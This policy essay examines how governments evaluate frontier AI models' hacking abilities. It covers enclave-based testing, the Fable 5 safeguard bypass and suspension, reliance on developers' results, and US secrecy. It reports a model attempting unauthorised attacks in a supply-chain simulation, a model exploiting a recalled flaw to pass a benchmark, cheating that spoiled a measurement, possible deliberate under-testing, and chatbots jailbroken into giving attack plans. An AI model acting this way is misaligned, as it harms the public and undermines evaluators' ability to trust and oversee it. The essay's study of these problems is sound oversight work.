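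The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Neither side had anything secret in the enclave, so the trial tested the procedure but not whether either side would trust it with something valuable.

In the second trial, Google let Singapore's AI Safety Institute test a closed Gemini model with private prompts, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026. AVERI, an independent research institute, ran a separate test with private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The evaluators couldn't see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google couldn't see the prompts.

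Google's technical report discloses three weaknesses. The evaluators could not inspect everything in the enclave, because removing Google's private code from the software that ran the model would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build needed a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up.

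Both trials aimed to keep the tests and the weights secret. Neither checked that customers were using the tested weights, although the same hashes could be used to do so. The trials also used sets of prompts, whereas a cyber range needs a constant two-way connection between the model and a simulated network. The model, or hidden code around it, could use that connection to send information out of the enclave.

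Model size is another obstacle. The Google trial ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such GPUs just to store them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many attested machines as the next step, so the method can't yet handle the largest models. They also speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its own test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. But the hashes they describe are computed as software loads, so the enclave would have to repeat them during the test to catch such a change.

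The American and British governments are still exploring the technique. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on tests in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. In *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, the UK government asks cloud companies and specialists in confidential computing and verification what they can offer. Neither document describes a working system for checking a released model.

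Government hackers, such as those at the NSA, have reason to want a setup that would let them run classified tasks on a developer's model without showing the developer the tasks or requiring it to hand over the model's weights.

### What cloud companies know

A cloud company can have four different roles in testing a model, and each gives it different evidence:

| Role | Example | Evidence the company may hold | Public record of supplying it to a government |
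|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the test copy | Microsoft in 2024, Google in 2026 | Access logs, hashes of stored files, attestation reports | Attestation in the two trials |
| Seller of another firm's model | Amazon, Google and Microsoft with Claude | Dates of version changes, customer accounts, reports of misuse | No public arrangement |
| Tester of another firm's model | Amazon with Fable 5 | Prompts, answers, methods | Amazon gave officials a report, on unknown terms |
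| Developer of its own model | Microsoft, Google | Training records, test results, release history, misuse data | Testing agreements that do not publicly promise logs |

A host can show who opened the test copy and whether the stored file changed, but it sees less when the enclave is more confidential. With a well-designed enclave, the host's logs show when the machine ran, but records of what the evaluators asked and what the model did have to come from inside the enclave.

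The unpublished American framework reportedly requires high-security environments with logging, but it isn't public whether cloud companies will run them. ExecutiveGov, citing NIST, reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, but doesn't say who would host them.

Cloud providers could help most with the period after launch. A provider that runs the weights on its own machines can record when the developer sent a new version and which version served each customer. It can also notice misuse, as far as its contracts let it read customers' prompts. Its access logs can't show changes the developer makes to systems the provider doesn't run, such as a classifier on the developer's own servers.

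Evaluators can also compare sales channels to see whether customers are getting the same product. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July 2026, it promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. An evaluator would have had to check all four channels to know whether they had the same safeguards.

Microsoft's agreements show how much companies have publicly committed to do. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced work with CAISI and UK AISI to test Microsoft's own frontier models and assess safeguards. With CAISI and NIST, the company will develop methods for adversarially testing models for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse them and points of failure. They plan to share datasets, frameworks and workflows so that others can reproduce the tests. The work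 also builds on Microsoft's tools for detecting compromised models.

Microsoft's announcement and UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* both describe joint plans to study ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Neither announcement promises access logs, version records or misuse data, or mentions other developers' models that Microsoft sells. Microsoft does collect some relevant information, since its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a programme for responding when its AI systems fail or people misuse them.

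Anthropic has made more specific promises as a developer. After the Fable 5 dispute, it said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, provide its threat reports before publication, and share new safeguards for independent testing. If it keeps the last promise, evaluators will be able to update a finding on safeguards after launch. They will still depend on Anthropic to tell them when something has changed.

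### Why Fable 5 went offline

A test by Amazon, a cloud provider, led to the suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

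It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model at the government's request. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but adds that Amazon may have been testing it on its own. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon may therefore be an informal tester for the government, with no published terms.

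On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026).

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's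 GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

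Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these answers gave attackers little new. It does not show what the same technique would have produced on harder tasks. To find out, testers would have to use it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can solve, and Anthropic does not say whether anyone did. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a small gap in the safeguards matters because it could expose the model's abilities, even if the first answers it lets through are harmless.

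UK AISI had also tested Fable 5's safeguards and reported early progress in bypassing them. SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish whether this contributed to the order. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to Amazon's findings instead.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days.

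Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic does not report any change to the underlying model, so earlier findings on its hacking ability should still apply. Findings on the June safeguards do not automatically apply to the new ones. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

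### When the host has a stake

Amazon had conflicting interests as a tester. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, provides much of Anthropic's computing power and sells competing models. Amazon lost from the suspension as an investor and a seller of Claude, which makes its warning easier to believe. But it may have gained as a competitor, and as a government supplier it had reason to be helpful. Outsiders cannot tell which interest mattered most, or whether any of them affected the report.

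The conflict of interest matters more for the severity of the finding than for the existence of the bypass, which Anthropic confirmed after reviewing the evidence. Anthropic has an equally obvious interest in the opposite answer on severity. Officials could have settled part of the dispute by running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several weaker models. They had less than a day between Amazon's call and the letter, unless they had seen the findings earlier. No public account shows that CAISI repeated the test before the order.

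Amazon's silence about its dealings with governments makes this worse. If Amazon had published the prompts after Anthropic fixed the problem, other researchers could have judged how serious it was without relying on either company. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a common scale that would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. It would make reports easier to compare, but these companies all develop or sell models, so a government that adopted the scale would still need its own testers to score jailbreaks.

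Investment and competition affect some kinds of evidence more than others. A host can't easily alter a hash that the evaluators computed themselves, even if it would gain from doing so. A seller's statement that it has seen no misuse is much weaker evidence, because reporting misuse would hurt its sales and outsiders can't check the accounts.

Attestation protects evaluators from a dishonest host only if the host and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude. Amazon was both host and chip manufacturer in the Cambridge prototype. Google was the developer, the host and the verifier of the attestation in its 2026 trial, although Intel and NVIDIA made the chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But each extra enclave gets a copy of the weights and the test, and a flaw in any enclave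 could leak both.

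## How far does the government's finding rest on the developer's own results?

Even when government evaluators run a hacking test themselves, the developer supplies the model and much of the information needed to interpret the score. The finding may therefore be only partly independent. How much this matters depends largely on whether the government's evidence and the developer's could be wrong for the same reason.

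### What developers supply

| Evidence | Who produces it | What evaluators can do | What goes wrong if it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version for testing | Developer | Repeat tests while access lasts, but accept that it matches the release unless they can compare fingerprints | The finding applies to a different model, or to one that still refuses some tasks |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Developer | Repeat | Known answers or a poor set-up distort the score |
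| Scores on private tests | Developer, or a company working with it | Accept, or inspect if they get the tasks and transcripts | Faulty or selective tests go unnoticed |
| Elicitation advice | Developer's engineers | Repeat the test with and without it | The model scores below its real ability |
| Training information | Developer | Mostly accept | Evaluators mistake memory for skill |
| Transcripts and reasoning | Evaluators record their own runs, but the reasoning comes from the developer | Inspect | Evaluators miss cheating, refusals or deliberate underperformance |
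| System card | Developer, often summarising outside tests | Inspect, and repeat some of the tests | Readers see only the results the developer selected |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates most of these problems. Which version is tested matters because safeguards can hide nearly all of a model's ability. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code showing that an attacker could use a flaw) under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders.

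OpenAI's automated hacking tests used four public benchmarks and two internal ones. Evaluators with a suitable version of Astra could rerun the public ones, and would have reason to check how it solved the tasks as well as its scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warns that this score may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

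The company therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A government could copy this method, but it would have to trust OpenAI's stated cutoff. It could avoid that by using only flaws that became public after OpenAI handed over the model, though there might be few of them.

A single reporting choice can also move a score across a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats and set the threshold for concern at 80%. The model scored 63%, but it refused many questions, and the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI published both figures. If it had given a government only the lower one, officials might have concluded that the model was below the threshold.

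UK AISI's own records of Astra were also incomplete. In long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. The institute had intended to use such summaries to monitor models during cyber tests. It could read Astra's raw reasoning in at least one other test, so the missing summaries did not affect all of its work.

Many readers first see a government's results in the developer's system card. OpenAI's card reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of UK AISI's supply-chain simulation. AISI published its own post on the simulation on 28 September, 25 days after the card, and Help Net Security reported a rate of 29.2%. Anyone who had read only the card would have seen a rate less than half as high. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, since the card mentions that AISI was running follow-up experiments.

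### What OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI found about Astra

OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold before any government published a measurement of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that, after internal evaluations, the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The system card's results on hacking ability come from OpenAI and Irregular, a private testing company, and none come from a government. UK AISI tested Astra before release, but its contributions to the card concern how the model behaves and how easily its overseers can monitor it.

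The most important evidence for the rating came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, with web access and up to 64 subagents, each working on part of the task.

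Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra started with an ordinary user's rights and gained full control within 12 hours.

UK AISI's results on the simulated network Zero Energy came out on 1 December, three months after OpenAI's announcement. They can be set beside some of the earlier tests, because all three organisations also tested GPT-5.6 Sol:

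| Who ran the test | Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI | Sandbox Bench: breaking out of software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular | FrontierCyber: finding and attacking flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
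| Irregular | CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| UK AISI | Zero Energy: taking over a simulated company network | 11 of 11 | None |

Three organisations all found that Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. They used different tasks, so one faulty benchmark cannot explain the improvement. But they all got the model from OpenAI, so they would all have been misled if OpenAI had supplied the wrong version.

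The results agree less on whether Astra can defeat well-protected targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It also solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category. OpenAI, by contrast, describes successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

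Both accounts could be accurate. Irregular tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra the web, dozens of subagents and more than a day to work. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Still, one half of OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two successful targets are a small sample from which to infer "many". OpenAI sensibly withholds the names of the products because their users may still be exposed, but this prevents most outsiders from checking the results. The companies and volunteers who maintain the software can check, since OpenAI says it reported the flaws to them. Published fixes that credit Astra would be evidence from people who did not build the model.

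The government result mainly supports the other half of the definition, which concerns complete attacks from a high-level goal. UK AISI did not need OpenAI's scores to produce it. The institute and SpecterOps built the range, and the institute ran the attempts. The median solve took 42.6 hours, so OpenAI does not seem to have restricted the institute to a small budget. It is unclear whether OpenAI advised on the scaffold. The institute did depend on OpenAI for a version of the model without safeguards, and it judged the result against OpenAI's definition of Critical.

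Irregular also tested how well the models evade detection, which Zero Energy could not test because it had no defenders. Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had hardly improved at staying hidden. A government that relied only on its own result might therefore overestimate how much more dangerous Astra is to a company with a good security team.

No such comparison is possible for the American tests. OpenAI has said it submitted Astra under the American framework, but the government has published no result, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA or CAISI ran their own tests or mostly read OpenAI's results.

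### Anthropic and UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity, according to Gold's CNN report, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. The company restricted the model to selected organisations and briefed senior American officials on what it could do. A claim like this is harder to interpret than an ordinary safety warning because it also promotes Anthropic's product as the best.

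UK AISI could check the claim without Anthropic's figures because it had already run the same tasks on other companies' models. Its records for easier tasks go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mythos Preview got further on The Last Ones than any other model UK AISI had tested on it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came second.

AISI set the tasks, the token limit and the number of attempts, but does not describe the scaffold in its account or say whether Anthropic helped with it. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full budget, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had five. This difference probably matters little for the conclusion, since Mythos Preview's nearest competitor also had ten.

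The institute's result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was ahead, but only for attacks on small, weakly defended networks.

Anthropic's lead over other companies also shrank quickly. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, though a newer version of Mythos Preview did better. AISI pointed out that its estimate of what the best models can do may change because a developer has improved an existing product. AISI knew about this improvement only because Anthropic gave it the newer version.

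### When a second test adds nothing

Suppose a developer and a government both test a model and both find it below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Whether their findings count as two pieces of evidence depends on how their errors are related.

Suppose that before testing, officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model exceeds the threshold. The test misses 20% of the models that exceed it and correctly clears 95% of those that don't. These figures are invented, and nobody has published such error rates for a government hacking test.

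Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 300 exceed the threshold and 700 do not. The test clears 60 of the dangerous models and 665 of the others. If it clears a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore

60 / (60 + 665) ≈ 8.3%

If the government then runs a test with the same error rates but independent errors, it clears 20% of the remaining 60 dangerous models, which is 12, and 95% of the 665 others, which is about 632. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing both tests is

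12 / (12 + 632) ≈ 1.9%

But if the government's test makes all the same errors as the developer's, it clears exactly the same 725 models. The chance stays at 8.3%, so the government has spent time and money without learning anything about the model.

Real cases are probably in between. If the second test reproduces the first result half the time and is independent otherwise, it clears 36 of the 60 dangerous models and about 648 of the others. A model cleared by both tests then has about a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, so the second test gives only part of the reassurance that officials might expect.

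The main benefit of an independent government test is that its result can differ from the developer's. Among the 725 models that the developer's test cleared, an independent test would flag about 81, of which 48 would be dangerous. A flag therefore raises the chance that a cleared model is dangerous from 8.3% to about 59%. A government test that shares all the developer's errors can't give officials this warning.

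A finding of danger needs less support from a second test. The first test flags 240 dangerous models and only 35 that are not dangerous, so a flagged model has about an 87% chance of being dangerous. This is partly why OpenAI's rating of Astra was fairly credible even before UK AISI published anything.

Problems such as a weak scaffold, refusals or a model that recognises tests could affect both the developer's test and the government's. Rerunning the developer's benchmark with the developer's software removes none of these problems. It does guard against false or careless reporting, because the government would notice if it could not reproduce the score. To find out whether the benchmark misses dangerous ability, evaluators need different tasks and ideally a different scaffold. They also need a version of the model that tries to do the work, which they usually have to request from the developer.

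CAISI has found problems that a developer had missed, though in a product rather than in a measurement of hacking ability. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that CAISI discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI cites the joint work as an example of voluntary cooperation that improved security.

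### Why evaluators lean on developers

Independent tests require staff, money and computing, and CAISI has little of each. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. If an experienced employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

It has also had trouble keeping leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has held both jobs since then.

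Developers test on a much larger scale than CAISI. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. That figure counts only the computing for Astra, not for the models attacking it. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that computing would cost about $400,000, or 4% of CAISI's annual budget. This covers only part of one developer's work on one model, and CAISI has agreements with five developers.

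Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. She thought its agreements with developers could provide more resources. If they did, CAISI would depend on the companies for the means of testing as well as for the models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would reduce that dependence if Congress agreed.

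The shortage affects which evidence an office uses. Running a few hacking attempts takes little work, but building a realistic cyber range takes months, and someone has to read the transcripts. An office that lacks the resources for this will be tempted to rerun a public benchmark, read the developer's private results and ask its engineers some questions. All of these are useful, but many of the errors the developer could have made would affect them too. METR likewise relied partly on OpenAI's scores when cheating ruined its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

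An evaluator with a small computing budget can save some money with optstop, a free tool from AISI that keeps running test questions where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable. The tool doesn't help with building new tasks, which is probably the bigger problem for CAISI.

UK AISI has far more money but still gets the unreleased model, the version without safeguards and any raw reasoning from the developer, so money doesn't guarantee independence either. Its budget does pay for a collection of private tasks and years of comparable scores, which is how it could test Anthropic's "far ahead" claim for itself.

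### Do developers know best how to test their own models?

One could reasonably object that governments should rely on developers, because nobody else is as good at getting a model to perform. The engineers who trained it know which prompts and tools it handles well, and they can give it far more computing power than a government can. If an independent test is weaker, it could make a dangerous model look safe.

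The Astra case partly supports this reply. OpenAI's experts, using their own agent software, carried out successful attacks on hardened targets, while Irregular, a specialist company, did not. The comparison is imperfect because the targets differed, but it is a reason not to assume that an outsider's lower result is more accurate. OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal abilities that it missed.

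A developer may not always want to get the best performance from its model, even if it knows how. A company close to a threshold may gain from a slightly lower score, and it can get one without lying if it stops testing early. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of the 12 companies it compared stated in their safety policies that they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. The seven included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not xAI, the fifth developer with a CAISI agreement. xAI may have changed its policy since December 2025.

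A government that receives only a version of a model trained to refuse much less might sometimes underestimate the model's abilities. OpenAI trained such a "helpful-only" version of Astra and used it in several biology tests. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. In another test, the helpful-only version did slightly better. OpenAI reported the higher score each time.

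Evaluators can use the developer's help without relying on its conclusion. They could run private tasks with both the developer's scaffold and their own, and count the better score. The developer's advice could then raise the result, but couldn't lower it below what the evaluators would have found alone, except by wasting computing time. UK AISI already accepts this kind of help in its work on safeguards. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week, using OpenAI tools that aren't available to the public.

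Developers' knowledge is most useful for showing that a model can do something. If OpenAI demonstrates that Astra can break into a browser, a competent outsider can check the result by rerunning the attack. But if a developer reports that its model could not do this, a government has no attack to rerun and has to judge whether the developer tried hard enough. The argument for relying on developers is therefore weakest when a government wants to declare a model safe.

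### What governments can test without permission

Governments can download and test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3. With these models, evaluators choose the tasks, scaffold and budget, and they have the deepest kind of access, which the developer can't withdraw.

The disadvantage of testing only open-weight models is that the most capable closed models go unmeasured. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. It later found a narrower gap. A government that tested only open-weight models would learn about a dangerous ability some months after a closed model had acquired it, when anyone could already download a model with that ability.

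Evaluators could use open-weight models to estimate roughly how much their standard test underestimates what models can do, including closed ones. They could test an open model with their standard set-up, then train it further on hacking tasks, give it a better scaffold and a larger budget, and measure how much its score improved. The margin might be different for a much more capable closed model, but a rough estimate would be better than none, and no company would have to agree to the experiment.

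Governments can also test released closed models by posing as ordinary customers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk (2026) describes the GAO's report, which Senator Maggie Hassan had requested. The report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

GAO's investigators tested whether four chatbots would help someone plan an attack. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. All four chatbots showed some resistance, and the companies' safeguards variously refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing. They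 assembled it into plans, which GAO judged largely viable after research, surveillance and consultation with experts.

GAO tested the chatbots' safeguards and did not measure whether a model could break into a computer system, even in the grid scenario. The plans combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and the investigators' own experience, so a viable plan does not show how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI asked GAO where the details had come from, and GAO referred to its description of its methods. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between the chatbots. The report withholds the prompts, which keeps them from criminals but prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

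Because GAO tested in secret, companies couldn't prepare a special version for the test or choose which records to share. GAO therefore knew it was testing what the public could use at the time. CAISI and UK AISI lack this advantage when they test by agreement.

A government could test hacking the same way, by buying ordinary access to a released model and connecting it to a simulated network. This would need no agreement with the developer. The test would show what the model does for a customer with the safeguards on, but little about its underlying ability. With Astra, it would probably find an exploit completion rate close to the 2.4% under standard access, and officials would not learn about the 92% figure unless they got past the safeguards or obtained vetted access. Covert tests also come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

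## Who can check the government's own findings?

To check a government hacking test, an outsider has to know how the government ran it. UK AISI publishes much of this information. American agencies publish very little of it about American models, and only partly because revealing hacking tests is dangerous.

### What outsiders can see

The benchmark and the threshold under Executive Order 14409 are classified, and only participating companies know the details of the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy about the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Campus Technology points out that customers won't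 know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass, or how one model compares with another.

Classification doesn't fully explain why CAISI is quiet, because its job, according to its NIST page, is to lead unclassified evaluations. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

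Both accounts need qualifying. CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, on 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August. CAISI therefore kept publishing on Chinese models for at least two months. The Associated Press' description fits the autumn better, since CAISI's page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news heading in late November. However, that page omits the Kimi K3 assessment, so it is not a complete record.

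American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi K3 assessment gives an average result of step 28.5 of 32 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" on The Last Ones, a simulated network, but does not name the models. AISI named Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 when it published their results on the same network. The two governments' joint evaluations in 2024 also named the American models they covered, so naming them was once normal for both governments.

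CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models also have gaps. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of these models (Khanna, 2026). He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* dates the removal to May, when the department took down a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

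UK AISI publishes far more. For the Astra models, it reported the number of attempts, the time and cost of each solve, the state of the safeguards and the misconfiguration that made the task easier. It also published an account of how its own agents had attacked real targets, which an agency that wanted only good publicity would have withheld. But UK AISI still decides what to publish and when. Readers can find weaknesses in a test from its reports, as Simon Willison did with the missing network controls, but can't confirm the score because outsiders can't rerun Zero Energy or read its transcripts.

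### How much of a test has to stay secret?

The case for keeping the tasks themselves secret is strong. Campus Technology notes that detailed offensive benchmarks could help attackers assess or improve their own systems. Published tasks and solutions also end up in training data, or models find them online during a test, as CAISI discovered with Cybench. Secrecy may also improve a test, because a classified benchmark could include unfixed flaws in real systems, which a public benchmark could not responsibly include.

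The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. A developer that knows the exact passing score could stop testing just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials. But the order already allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies with most reason to aim below the threshold may learn roughly where it is. OpenAI has published its own definition of "Critical" in words, and it is hard to see how that helped any attacker. The government could describe its threshold in similarly general terms and keep the passing score secret.

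Neither argument justifies keeping the model version secret. A hash can identify the version without revealing anything useful about the weights. A developer may want to hide an unreleased product from competitors, and the order requires nondisclosure protections, but most of that reason for secrecy disappears at launch. The number of attempts and the token budget are no more sensitive. Publishing them could embarrass officials by showing that the government tested too little, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to break into a network.

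Individual testers at an intelligence agency have good reason to stay anonymous, but in most cases the agency itself doesn't. If the agency isn't named, readers can't tell whether the NSA or CAISI ran its own tests or officials only read the developer's results.

The finding itself is more awkward to publish, because criminals could use it to choose which model to steal or jailbreak. But developers already advertise their models' cyber capabilities, as Anthropic did when it called Mythos Preview "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity. Evaluators should still keep the prompts for a working jailbreak private, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

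The Kimi K3 assessment is a useful precedent. It reports the number of attempts on The Last Ones, the 100-million-token limit, the state of the safeguards, error bars and how the range differs from a real network, without revealing how to solve it. The American government evidently considered those details safe to publish about a Chinese model.

A government can publish its findings and still get voluntary access to models. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised supply-chain attacks on 28 September, and six weeks later OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test. OpenAI is only one developer and may have had other reasons to cooperate, but its example counts against an argument officials could make for secrecy, that American developers give access voluntarily and might stop if the government embarrassed them. That argument still seems better than the one about danger to the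 public, and it applies to every detail of a test.

### Is the evaluator independent?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake, which the organisation says weakens the framework's credibility.

Many agencies do both jobs, however. According to the Associated Press, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and writes the national safety standards. But it shares its crash data with the public, and anyone with enough money can buy the same car and repeat the test. Outsiders can't see the data from an NSA test of an unreleased model or repeat that test. The Federation's objection is therefore much stronger against a secret standard than against a public one. The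 other officials the director must consult don't solve the problem, because they all work for the same president.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI reports informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

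The White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". The statement neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement.

No source has described the White House changing a finding. Still, the informality is worrying, because a request made in conversation leaves little evidence for an inspector to find later. CAISI's staff also have a recent reason to be careful, if Transformer's reporting is right. Transformer says that the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, in April partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. That job would have given him a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's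 models, but the usual remedy is to keep the person out of those tests.

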